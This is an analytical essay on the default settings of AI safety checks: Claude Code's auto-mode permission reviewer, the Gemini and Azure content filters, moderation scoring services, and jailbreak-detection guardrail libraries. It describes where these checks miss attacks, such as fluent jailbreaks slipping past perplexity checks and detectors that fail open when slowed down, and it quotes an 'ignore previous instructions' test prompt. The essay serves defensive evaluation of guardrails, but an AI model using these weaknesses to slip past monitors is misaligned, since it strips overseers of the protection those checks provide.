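There is good reason to doubt that the 13.6% figure describes developers at work. The company that ran the comparison also sells the product and wanted to change its default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a similar problem in a laboratory study of browser warnings, where over 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click past a warning, some because they felt safe there. The 89% figure gives only half of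 the automatic check's operating point, because the announcement omits the false positive rate.

Data from real sessions also favour the automatic check, though by less. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The automatic check also misses some harmful actions, and Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* warns that it "does not guarantee safety".

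### The change of default in August 2026

Anthropic responded by changing the default. It had introduced the automatic check, called auto mode, as a research preview in March 2026 and opened it to all Claude Code users in July. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Anthropic kept auto mode opt-in for Claude Enterprise, developers using its API, and customers on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms, to give administrators time to review the change.

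In auto mode, the second model tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If Anthropic's server reviews an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code does not run it.

The new default is looser than the old one in some ways and stricter in others. It removes most prompts for people who had kept them, but it also ignores allow-rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run. A developer who had allowed every Python command therefore gets more checking in auto mode than before. People who had set a different starting mode, including the one that bypasses permissions, could be asked once whether to switch, and kept their setting if they declined.

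In recent versions of the software, Anthropic now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan and provider. Organisations that use its configuration for American health-privacy rules still start with manual approval (the value still called "default" in the settings file). Runs with no person present also start with manual approval, and Claude Code then denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it.

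Anthropic had reasons besides safety to make the change. Agents that don't stop for approval can work longer, and the company reports that teams using auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes for review. Those teams had chosen to adopt it, so the figure doesn't isolate the mode's effect.

### Browser warnings as a test

Claude Code's history suggests that people override a default that interrupts them often and keep one they do not notice. Browser security warnings offer a test of this, because browsers show some warnings more often than others and handle some threats without prompting the user. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, among users who had agreed to share data, and counted how often people clicked past a warning to reach the page.

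The results only partly fit the first half of the condition. Users clicked past 7.2% of Firefox's malware warnings and 23.2% of Chrome's. For phishing, where a site poses as another to steal passwords, the figures were 9.1% and 18.0%. Users heeded most of these warnings. They clicked past a much larger share of certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify a site's identity (33.0% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome). In Chrome, users were most likely to click past the most common kinds of certificate error. The rate was 81.8% for the most common, a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, and 57.4% for expired certificates, which were rarer.

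Frequency alone can't explain this, though. Over about five weeks, Chrome browsers that showed at least one certificate warning averaged 3.7 of them, while those that showed at least one malware warning averaged 2.8. Such a small difference is unlikely to triple the share of people who click through. False alarms are a more plausible reason. Nearly all malware warnings were correct, whereas many certificate warnings came from harmless mistakes in a website's setup. Claude Code's prompts were frequent and mostly about routine commands, so the condition should probably be that people override a default that often interrupts them for no good reason.

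The design of a warning also affects how often people click past it. By default, Firefox remembered an exception for a site and did not warn about the same certificate again, while Chrome repeated its warning at every visit. Remembering exceptions may have preserved Firefox users' attention, but it lowers the click-through rate even if people pay no more attention, because later visits produce no warning to click past. Chrome also gave people no way past some certificate errors on important sites, which could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) later reported in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* that better designs had led more people to heed warnings, so a strict default that interrupts people can still work.

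The browser study provides less evidence about the second half of the condition. When a page loaded a script from a dangerous address, Firefox silently blocked the script and Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning. Silent blocking gives users no prompt to dismiss, but the researchers did not count how many people switched off either browser's protection. Their figures therefore cover prompts that people leave on and ignore, not settings that people change.

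Users also change defaults that don't interrupt them, such as a coding agent's default model. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 27% of developers usually kept the default model, and 73% matched the model to the difficulty of the task. A model's effects on cost and quality are easy to see, as were the effects of the settings that administrators in Xu's study changed most.

A content filter's threshold usually doesn't interrupt the developer or have easily visible effects. Its false alarms interrupt the product's customers, who usually can't change the setting. If the reasoning from Claude Code carries over, developers would keep the default threshold much longer than Claude Code users kept the permission prompts, whether or not the threshold is a good one.

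## What do moderation services block when nothing is configured?

If most developers keep a filter's default threshold, the vendor largely decides what the filter blocks. Vendors' defaults differ widely, and Google has reversed its own. In July 2024, the Gemini API, which developers' programs use to send requests to Google's Gemini models, blocked several kinds of harmful content by default. On current Gemini models, the only filters that run by default are a small set that nobody can switch off.

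### Google's reversal

In 2024 the API had four adjustable filters, for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Each rated the probability that a prompt or an answer was unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. According to Google, the default was "Block some", which blocked anything rated medium or high. Developers could loosen this setting in their code. In AI Studio, Google's web tool for trying the models, they could adjust the filters but not turn them off.

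By the time of Gemini 2.0, Google listed "Block none" as the default for newer stable models and "Block some" for the rest. It had also added a filter for questions about elections, which by default blocked nothing on Gemini 2.0 Flash but was set to "Block most", the strictest level, on most other models in AI Studio. Google's current *Safety settings* page lists "Off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 and every later model. The same default applies to a new filter for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

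Google attributes the change to "the model's inherent safety". The argument is that a model which already refuses harmful requests doesn't need a second check in most products, which is reasonable, since every extra filter adds false alarms. But the page gives no figures for how often the models refuse or how much harmful content the filters used to catch. Google Cloud, which sells the same models to businesses, warns that they can still produce harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly asks for them, and offers the filters as a remedy. A separate filter may also catch a harmful answer that the model produces because of a jailbreak.

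Google reversed its default but hardly changed its advice to developers. In 2024 it told them that the default filter suited most uses and that they should adjust it only if their application consistently required this. Google now gives almost the same advice about a default of no filter. A developer who followed this advice and upgraded from Gemini 1.5 to 2.5 would have lost all the adjustable filtering without changing any safety settings. McKenzie and colleagues found that people read defaults as recommendations, and developers who did so here would have received two opposite recommendations.

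Customers might not have noticed the new default, because the documentation lagged behind the product. The Gemini 2.0 version of Google Cloud's page gave the new default in one paragraph and the old one in another. The page now lists "Off" as the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but a code sample further down still marks medium as the default. The same lag could explain why Google's Firebase guide disagreed with Google Cloud about the default. Sending a test prompt is more reliable than reading the documentation, and Microsoft recommends doing so to customers who want to confirm that its default filter is running.

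Developers cannot turn off some protections. Google always blocks content that endangers children. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, the newer Firebase guide, also lists built-in protections against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and a fixed filter that blocks answers likely to expose sensitive personal data, such as financial account numbers.

"Off" and "Block none" both let everything through the adjustable filters, but the API returns ratings for each message only under "Block none". Those ratings show the developer what a stricter setting would have caught. Developers who keep the current default, "Off", don't get this evidence, which might prompt them to change the setting. On Google Cloud, "Block none" is also restricted, and some customers can't use it with stable models, so getting ratings without blocking can be harder than turning the filters off.

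### Probability and severity

A filter that rates only the probability that content is unsafe does not measure how severe the harm would be. Google illustrates this with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might get the higher probability of being unsafe, though many people would consider the second more severe. At "Block some", the filter could block the first sentence and allow the second. Elkan's cost formula would set a lower threshold for severe content, because missing it does more harm, but a filter that uses only probability can't make that distinction within a category.

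Google's enterprise platform scores severity separately from probability. By default, its API blocks a response if either score reaches the chosen level. In one of Google Cloud's sample outputs, an answer has a hate speech probability of 0.11, which counts as negligible, and a severity of 0.28, which counts as low. At the strictest level, the default method would block this answer for hate speech, but the probability-only method would allow it. The platform's web console uses probability alone, so the same named level can block different content when set in the console than when set in code. For recent models, these methods apply only if someone has turned a filter on.

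### Microsoft's Azure filter

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for running OpenAI's models, checks prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. The default setting blocks medium and high. In Microsoft's examples, "I hate you! You are so stupid." is rated low and passes, while a statement that old people should stay in nursing homes instead of being hired is rated medium and blocked.

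Microsoft has changed several other Azure defaults, making most of them stricter. A version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* from about 2024 lists jailbreak detection as off by default. By February 2025, Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* listed it as on, and it remains on by default today. Microsoft also turned on detection of copyrighted text and code by default. Detection of indirect attacks, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a document, was still off in the 2025 version and is not on the current list of defaults.

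Microsoft has loosened its default filter for image generation. An older page, *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio*, gives low severity as the threshold for the image model DALL-E, so the filter blocked everything above "safe". The current threshold for image generation models is medium.

Every Azure customer can adjust the four harm thresholds, but turning the filters off requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" can apply, and Microsoft says that "it is not possible to become a managed customer" at present. This notice appears in versions of the documentation from about 2024 and February 2025, and Microsoft still displayed it in December 2025. For most customers, the loosest available setting has therefore been to block only high-severity content. However, in February 2025 any customer could turn off jailbreak detection without approval.

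Only someone with the role of account owner or higher can configure Microsoft's guardrails, and that person can override the checks for the four harms but not delete them. If a customer removes a custom guardrail from a model, the Microsoft default returns. Customers can also name a custom guardrail in an individual request, but requests that contain images get the default instead. A product that sets its guardrail this way could therefore apply one policy to a typed question and another to the same question with a photo attached.

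Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes how the restriction affected a startup whose product handles sensitive material. The company had already set its filter to block only high-severity content, but the filter still blocked a prompt. Bell's team found nothing in the text that justified a high rating. They removed anything that someone might misread, and the filter blocked it again. They then applied to have the filters turned off. Microsoft refused, giving the reason as "Unmanaged", and said it wasn't accepting applications for managed status. Bell called this "a serious blocker" for a product that had taken a year to build.

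Another customer, JDA (2026), rewrote an agent's instructions in clinical language, but the agent's search results kept triggering the violence filter. JDA asked how to get approval for a legitimate professional use, and a Microsoft moderator replied that other customers had run into the same problem. Forum posts can't show how common the problem is, because customers whose filters work have little reason to write. There is also only Bell's word that the block was a false alarm. But both customers had tried to get around the default, so inertia can't explain why their filters stayed on.

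Microsoft's own advice could also lead customers to move a threshold the wrong way. In its list of best practices, Microsoft recommends starting restrictive by using "higher severity thresholds" and then adjusting downward, but on Azure a higher threshold blocks less. A customer who followed the wording literally would start with the loosest setting and then tighten it.

### Services that only return scores

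OpenAI's moderation service doesn't block anything by itself, so a developer who requests moderation but never writes code to act on the result gets no protection. OpenAI's *Moderation* suggests using the flag in the result for a first decision and the raw scores for logging or human review.

The flag's thresholds seem to differ between categories. In the guide's sample result for a frame from a war film, the service does not flag graphic violence at a score of 0.38, but the forum user in *Understanding category_scores moderation values* reported a flag for violence at only 0.35. Unless OpenAI changed the model between the two results, the threshold must be lower for violence than for graphic violence. A reply in the forum complains that the service doesn't return these thresholds. Without them, developers can't tell how close a message came to being flagged.

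An application that automatically blocks flagged answers could also block safe refusals. OpenAI warns that a refusal may trigger the flag if it discusses the harmful content it is refusing to provide. If an application displays an answer word by word as the model writes it, the moderation scores arrive only once the answer is complete, when the user may already have read it.

Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores text from 0 to 1 on toxicity but does not flag it. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. News sites used the API to moderate comments. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and became the standard measure of toxicity in research. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied the API,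 including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data.

Perspective has no default threshold, so its users must choose one. *Digital Guardians* (2025), which tested several services on comments in German newspapers, cites a recommendation of 0.7 to 0.9 for research. *The Constant in HATE* (2024), a study of Reddit, used 0.75, also citing Perspective's documentation. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an influential set of prompts for testing whether models produce toxic text, labelled anything above 0.5 as toxic. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests for language models, also used 0.5, so it counts an answer scoring 0.6 as unsafe even though that answer would be acceptable at the recommended thresholds. Hartmann and colleagues describe such choices as ad hoc and often unreported.

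The score's meaning is also open to dispute. *RealToxicityPrompts* treats it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated the model. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, which real comment sections seldom are. If s is the score and r is the real share of toxic comments, and nothing else differs between the two settings, the corrected probability is

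p(toxic) = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × (1 − r))

If 5% of comments are toxic, a comment scoring 0.7 has about an 11% chance of being toxic, and one scoring 0.9 has about a 32% chance. A site that removed every comment scoring around 0.7 would mostly remove harmless ones. The recommended thresholds look strict only if the score is read as the probability that a comment is toxic.

A fixed threshold also did not keep producing the same decisions, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes a February 2023 rescoring of the *RealToxicityPrompts* data, which originally had about 22,000 toxic prompts. At the same threshold of 0.5, that number fell by 49%, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a widely used benchmark. Shire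 and Kim measured a similar effect when they replaced the model under a frozen probe. Google Cloud, by contrast, states that it does not update the adjustable filter of a Gemini model it has already released, although a new model may bring a new filter.

In some uses, no threshold would have worked well. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 for detecting incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. They also report that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Any of the thresholds above would catch the English word and miss the Hindi one, and a threshold low enough to catch both would probably flag a lot of harmless English.

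Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026, whatever its settings, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and offers no help with moving to another tool. An application that treats a missing score as harmless will let unscored comments through from January 2027, even if its threshold stays the same.

The defaults compare as follows.

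| Service | Default state | Default threshold | Who may loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API, July 2024 | Adjustable filters on | Medium probability of harm | Any developer, in code |
| Gemini API and Google Cloud, Gemini 2.5 and later | Adjustable filters off, core protections on | None | Nobody can remove the core protections |
| Azure OpenAI | On for prompts and answers | Medium severity | Account owners can move it to high; only approved managed customers can turn it off |
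| OpenAI moderation | Scores and flags a message on request, blocks nothing | Built into the flag; value not given | The developer, by using the raw scores |
| Perspective API | Scores a message on request, until 31 December 2026 | None; 0.7 to 0.9 recommended for research | Whoever uses the score |

### One question under each default

Suppose a pupil asks a school's history chatbot how the organisers of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda carried out the killings. The question is reasonable, and a good answer has to describe violence. No one has published a test of these services on this question, so the outcomes here follow from the services' written rules and a few invented scores.

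Under Gemini's 2024 default, the pupil's question passes if the filter rates its probability of being unsafe as low. If the rating is medium, the API blocks the question and the pupil sees whatever error message the school has written. With a current Gemini model, no adjustable filter examines the question and the core protections that Google lists don't cover it, so the response depends on the model itself.

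Azure's default settings would probably block an ordinary history lesson about genocide. They block medium-severity violence, which Microsoft defines to include historical references to genocide, even without endorsement or glorification. The classifier may rate a particular wording lower. A school could block only high-severity violence instead, but that would also allow other medium-severity content, such as fantasies about violent acts and requests for advice on hurting an animal. The school may not want to allow those, and the threshold can't separate them from the history lesson.

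OpenAI's service might return a violence score of 0.42 and set the flag to true. If the school's software refuses every flagged message, the pupil gets no answer. If the software only logs it, the pupil gets an answer, though that answer may also be flagged because it describes the killings. The service's default determines only whether the message is flagged, and the school's developer had to write the code that determines what happens next.

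Perspective measures rudeness, so it would probably give this polite question a low score. If words such as "genocide" and "killings" pushed the score up to 0.6, the question would count as toxic under the threshold in *RealToxicityPrompts* but not under the recommended thresholds. A low score would be little help in deciding whether the chatbot should answer, because a polite request for help with a murder isn't toxic in Jigsaw's sense either.

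### How many customers change these settings

In their documentation for these settings, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI don't report how many customers change them. Bell's company had moved its thresholds as far as it could, but two forum posts aren't enough to estimate how many customers make changes. Hartmann and colleagues also don't count how many papers used each threshold.

If vendors published counts, Azure's would have the same weakness as Meta's figures for Teen Accounts. Customers who want no filter but can't get approval would be counted with those who are happy to keep it on. It would be more useful to count how many customers had moved a threshold to the loosest level available to them, and how many had applied for approval.

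The share of Gemini developers found to be using the default settings would depend heavily on the date of the count. In 2024, developers who wanted the adjustable filters off had to change the default, but today they can leave the settings alone. The share could therefore have risen sharply even if nobody's preferences had changed. Google may have changed its default to match what many developers had already chosen, much as Anthropic did with Claude Code, but the only reason Google gives is the model's safety.

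Public code could provide an independent estimate, since a Gemini application that changes the default has to specify its setting somewhere. Researchers would have to exclude copied examples, because the sample code on Google's current page sets the hate speech filter to its strictest level. A developer who pasted it in without reading it would look like one who had deliberately tightened the default.

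## What do guardrail libraries do as installed?

A guardrail library checks nothing until a developer installs it and specifies which checks to run, whereas Microsoft's hosted filter on Azure blocks harmful messages before the developer has written any code for it. The quickest way to specify a library's checks is to copy an example from the documentation. A library's behavior in practice therefore depends on both its built-in defaults and its makers' examples, which sometimes differ.

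### A check that only keeps a log

Guardrails AI, a company with an open-source library of the same name, offers checks that developers install one at a time. One of them, described in Guardrails AI's *Toxic Language*, looks for toxic text in a model's answers. By default, it scores each sentence of an answer with toxic-bert, a classifier for insults, threats, obscenity and similar categories. A sentence fails if any score exceeds the threshold, which is 0.5 unless the developer changes it. The company writes that 0.5 "worked best" in its experiments and links to them, but doesn't name the measure it used.

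After the import statements, the shortest example on the page has two lines:

```
guard = Guard().use(ToxicLanguage)
guard.validate("some text")
```

The first line sets up the check with its default settings, and the second runs it on a piece of text. Neither specifies what to do if the text fails. Guardrails AI lists the default action as "noop", short for "no operation", which logs the failure and returns the text unchanged.

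Suppose a developer copies these lines into a customer-service chatbot and replaces "some text" with the model's answer, which includes an insult that scores 0.9. Under noop, the check detects the insult, but the customer still sees it. The check also returns a result showing the failure, but the copied code doesn't use it. Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* shows the same behaviour with a sentence containing a name and an email address. The result marks the sentence as failed but returns the text unchanged. A developer who runs the short example as printed won't discover this, because "some text" is harmless and should pass whatever the action is.

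A longer example on the toxic-language page sets the action to "exception". An insulting sentence then stops the program with an error that quotes the sentence, and the developer's code determines what the customer sees instead. Both examples use the same classifier and threshold, so a benchmark that measured only detection would give them the same recall and false positive rate, although only the longer one keeps the insult from the customer.

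Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* uses the answer "damn you!" to compare "noop" with the library's other actions. With "noop" the user sees the whole answer. With "fix" the library deletes the offending word and the user sees "you!", and with "refrain" the user sees nothing. A developer can also have the library ask the model for a new answer.

Some of Guardrails AI's descriptions fit the "fix" action better than the default, noop. On the toxic-language page, the company describes the check as returning the text with the toxic sentences removed, but noop does not remove them. A comment in the company's example for a similar check, BertToxic, also describes the toxic sentence as being removed, but the example never sets an action. Developers who relied on either description could think the check was removing toxic text when it was only logging it.

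Guardrails AI later changed the default from noop to raising an exception, explaining in its guide to version 0.6.0 that noop was "unintuitive for new users" and caused confusion about whether the checks were working. According to Snyk, a security company that tracks software packages, the library had reached version 0.10.2 by June 2026, so a new installation should raise an exception. But the toxic-language page still lists noop, and so does the page for a newer version of the check that uses a language model. Those pages may be out of date, or the checks may set noop themselves, which would override the library's default. A developer can find out by running an insulting sentence through the check without setting an action.

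An exception is also easier to notice. If a developer forgets to handle it, the chatbot will crash on the first toxic answer, and somebody will report the crash. Under noop, the same oversight could go unnoticed for years. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends exceptions for complex applications because they let the developer respond differently to different failures.

There is still a good case for a default that only logs. A team that doesn't yet know how many false alarms a check will produce can run it on real traffic for a week and count them before it blocks anything. Cisco's guardrail proxy, which sits between an application and a model, has this kind of default. The guardrail is off at first, and when a developer turns it on, it starts in "observe" mode, which records an alert for anything it would have blocked. This works if someone reads the alerts and later switches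 to the mode that blocks.

Other software may override the library's default. MLflow, an open-source platform for developing and evaluating AI applications, includes Guardrails AI's checks to grade answers. MLflow's code explicitly sets noop, so the library's change in version 0.6.0 did not affect it. That setting suits grading, because every answer must get a result and there is no customer to protect.

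The default threshold has apparently changed too, from 0.25 in Guardrails AI's *toxic_language*, an older walkthrough of the same check, to 0.5. The older version used a different classifier, whose scores may run higher or lower, so the higher threshold doesn't by itself mean the check became more lenient.

### A threshold set at an average

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails offers two simple checks for jailbreaks, both based on perplexity. This is a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N tokens (words or parts of words) that actually come next, then

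perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for fluent, predictable prose and very high for random characters. NVIDIA computes perplexity with GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019.

The length-per-perplexity check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result exceeds 89.79. A prompt with a length of 1,800 and a perplexity of 20 scores 90, so the check flags it. A prompt of the same length with a perplexity of 30 scores 60 and passes. The check therefore flags long, predictable text. This includes many jailbreaks that people write by hand, such as a page of fluent instructions to play a character without rules, as well as many harmless documents.

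NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* explains where the default of 89.79 comes from. NVIDIA collected jailbreaks and harmless prompts from several public datasets, computed the score for each, and used the jailbreaks' mean score as the default. This method ignores how harmless prompts score and how serious each kind of error is. A few jailbreaks also score very high (up to 1,380.55), which pulls the mean well above the median of 47.32. At the default, the check detected 31.19% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7.44% of the harmless prompts.

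NVIDIA also publishes the quartiles of both sets of scores, the values that divide each set into four equal parts. Readers can use the quartiles to get a rough idea of how the results on the same prompts would have differed with other thresholds.

| Threshold | Where the value comes from | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116.94 | Upper quartile of jailbreaks | 25% | At most 7.44% |
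| 89.79 (default) | Mean of jailbreaks | 31.19% | 7.44% |
| 47.32 | Median of jailbreaks | 50% | Between 7.44% and 25% |
| 18.78 | Upper quartile of harmless prompts | Between 50% and 75% | 25% |
| 12.90 | Lower quartile of jailbreaks | 75% | Between 25% and 50% |

Lowering the threshold to 47.32 would raise recall from 31% to 50% but cause more false alarms. Catching three quarters of the jailbreaks would mean flagging more than a quarter of the harmless prompts. A harmless prompt had the highest score in the collection, 3,418.62. The default is crude, but tuning can't make this check a good detector, because the scores of jailbreaks and harmless prompts overlap too much.

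### Ten thousand prompts at the default

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 prompts, of which 1% are jailbreaks, and the length-per-perplexity check performs as it did on NVIDIA's data. It flags about 31 of the 100 jailbreaks and about 737 of the 9,900 harmless prompts, so only about 4% of its flags are correct. On a test set that was half jailbreaks, about 81% of its flags would be correct.

A reviewer would have to read about 25 flagged prompts to find one jailbreak. If the chatbot instead refused every flagged prompt, it would refuse about one harmless prompt in 13. Compared with having no check, the developer catches 31 jailbreaks but gets 737 false alarms. By the reasoning behind Elkan's formula, that is worthwhile only if missing a jailbreak is at least 24 times as bad as refusing a harmless prompt. That might be true for a chatbot that can move money, but probably isn't for one that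 recommends films.

The real false positive rate could be lower. When NVIDIA inspected the false alarms, it found some prompts that the datasets had labelled wrongly and many that resembled system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. Users of a simple question-answering product rarely write such prompts, and NVIDIA considers the check generally safe there. But even if the rate were half as high, only about 8% of the flags would be correct. The rate could be much higher for a coding assistant or a Spanish-language chatbot that kept the default. NVIDIA intends both of its perplexity checks for English and warns of significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code, but it gives no figures for either.

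The other check measures the perplexity of the beginning and end of a prompt and flags the prompt if either value exceeds 1,845.65. It targets attacks produced by GCG, an automated method that searches for a gibberish-looking string that makes a model comply with a request. Its results look far better than the first check's. It detected 49 of 50 such attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.04%. If all 100 jailbreaks in the example were of this type, the check would catch 98 of them and flag about four harmless prompts, so 96% of its flags would be correct.

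The 49 out of 50 result was guaranteed because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so 49 of them had to be at or above it. scikit-learn's guide warns against the similar mistake of choosing a threshold on the data used to train the classifier. The false positive rate is better evidence because NVIDIA measured it on prompts it hadn't used to set the threshold. The check examines only prompts of more than 20 words, and a jailbreak in fluent English would probably pass because its perplexity is low.

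Both checks are off until the developer adds them to the configuration. NVIDIA's tutorial *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* shows how to do this and gives both thresholds to copy, once for testing and again for production. The developer then tries two prompts. The bot refuses the first, a request for help with stealing from a charity followed by GCG-style gibberish, and answers the second, which asks what the bot can help with. Both decisions are correct, but the attack is of the one type that the checks detect well, and the tutorial doesn't mention the 31.19%.

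### A required threshold

OpenAI Guardrails, a separate product from the company's moderation service, has a jailbreak check in which a language model reads up to the last ten turns of a conversation and returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the user is attempting a jailbreak. According to OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, the developer must specify both the model and the threshold, so neither strictly has a default. But the example configuration has a threshold of 0.7, and the tuning advice begins "Start at 0.7." The example's model is GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI labels "default" in its table of results.

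OpenAI tested the check on 4,000 conversations, half of them jailbreaks. It doesn't report the recall or the false positive rate at 0.7, so a developer who follows the advice can't look up the resulting operating point. The published figures do allow an estimate of what GPT-4.1 mini can achieve. At 90% recall its precision was 96.8%, and since half the conversations were harmless,

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.90 × 0.032 / 0.968 ≈ 3%

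In 10,000 conversations, 1% of them jailbreaks, the detector would catch about 90 of the 100 jailbreaks and raise about 295 false alarms, so 23% of its flags would be right. This is much better than NVIDIA's length-per-perplexity check, though the two companies used different data.

At a false positive rate of 1%, however, GPT-4.1 mini's recall was zero. This is probably because it gives its highest confidence to more than 1% of harmless conversations, so even the strictest useful threshold produces too many false alarms. At 95% recall its precision fell to 50%, which is what a check that flagged everything would get on this test. OpenAI suggests raising the threshold to between 0.8 and 0.9 for fewer false alarms, or lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler attempts, but such changes may do very little with this model because its scores are so coarse.

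Changing the model matters much more. The larger GPT-4.1 caught essentially every jailbreak at a false positive rate of 1%. In the example, that means 100 catches and 99 false alarms, so about half the flags would be right. However, the median check took 3.0 seconds instead of 1.5. OpenAI's test may overstate GPT-4.1's accuracy, because the same model wrote most of the text in the harmless conversations and its own style may be easy for it to recognise. Even if the gap were smaller, the choice of model would still be the more important setting.

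OpenAI's *Tripwires* describes a default action stricter than noop, in which a detected violation raises an exception and blocks the request unless the developer has chosen to handle violations differently. This helps only if the relevant check is running, and the sample configuration in OpenAI's *Quickstart* has no jailbreak check. It filters web addresses, moderates user messages for hate and violence, and looks for email addresses and phone numbers in answers. A developer who copied it would also get no moderation for self-harm or sexual content. The quickstart in Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* also lacks a jailbreak check, though it sets up checks for personal data and for keywords such as passwords.

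### Libraries that leave the blocking to the developer

Meta's LlamaFirewall flags messages but doesn't block them by itself. *How to use LlamaFirewall* begins with an example that scans user messages with a classifier called Prompt Guard and sets no threshold. The scan marks a question about the weather "allow" and an order to ignore previous instructions "block", with a score of 0.95 for the latter. The example then prints both results and ends. In a real product, the message marked "block" would still reach the model unless the developer wrote code to stop it. The example also scans only what users type, so instructions hidden in a document that the model retrieves would need another scan.

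LLM Guard, from the security company Protect AI, works in much the same way. The example in Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* sets a threshold of 0.5, and the scanner returns a verdict and a risk score for the application to act on. According to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, Protect AI no longer maintains the library and last released a version in May 2025, but developers can still install it. Zhang and colleagues found that software makers mostly revise defaults after users report trouble, but LLM Guard has no maintainer left to make such changes.

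The table shows what a developer gets by copying one example from each library.

| Example | Threshold | What happens to a flagged message |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI, short toxic-language example | 0.5, built in | The library logs it and returns it unchanged, or raises an exception if the newer default applies |
| NeMo Guardrails, jailbreak tutorial | 89.79 and 1,845.65, in the copied text | The bot gives a fixed refusal |
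| OpenAI Guardrails, jailbreak example | 0.7, in the copied text | The library raises an exception |
| LlamaFirewall, first example | Not set in the example | The program prints "block" and continues |
| LLM Guard, prompt injection example | 0.5, in the copied text | The scanner returns a verdict and the program continues |

### What happens when the check breaks

Jailbreak detection in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails fails open, which means that if the detector refuses the connection, takes too long or returns an error, the library logs the failure and lets the prompt through. The application receives no error, so NVIDIA warns that an outage removes the protection "without a visible signal". Microsoft's filter also lets requests through when it is down, but it attaches an error message to the reply. NVIDIA advises developers to monitor the detector and to combine it with checks that don't depend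 on an outside service.

This risk of losing the perplexity checks unnoticed comes with the setup NVIDIA recommends for production, which runs them on a separate server. By default, the checks run inside the developer's own program and don't depend on a separate server, but NVIDIA recommends this only for testing. In NVIDIA's measurements, the checks took an average of 3.2 seconds per prompt inside the program on an ordinary processor, and about 0.1 seconds on a separate server with a graphics processor.

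OpenAI Guardrails also fails open by default. If a check can't run, the library reports that it found no violation and the request continues. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, which is confusing because engineers usually use the term for a device that becomes harmless when it breaks, such as a train that brakes if it loses air pressure. Developers have to turn on the stricter "fail-secure" mode, which raises an error instead. Mend, a software security company, has the same two modes and default in its guardrail library, but its results include a field that shows the check failed to run.

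A short outage hardly changes how much a filter catches. If a detector with 90% recall is down 1% of the time, its overall recall falls to about 89%. A permanent fault is far worse. OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of why a check can't run. If a developer mistypes the name, or keeps using a model after its maker has withdrawn it, the detector's recall could be zero for months while every request appears to pass.

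Failing open keeps a product working. If the filter on a shop's chatbot goes down for ten minutes, most customers are better off with unfiltered answers than with none. Failing open is riskier for an agent that can delete files or send payments, because one bad action may do more harm than a ten-minute wait. For that reason, Claude Code's auto mode doesn't run an action if Anthropic's server returns no verdict on it. An attacker could also, in principle, exploit failing open by slowing a detector down, perhaps with very long prompts, until it times out and lets a message through.

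### Does a copied example act as a default?

OpenAI's jailbreak check has no default threshold under the strict definition, because it requires developers to set one. A developer who copies 0.7 from the documentation has specified a value but hasn't necessarily thought about it. The effect on users is the same as if 0.7 had been built in. The psychological explanations for why people keep defaults also apply here. Copying takes less effort than testing, and a number in the maker's documentation looks like a recommendation, which in OpenAI's case it is.

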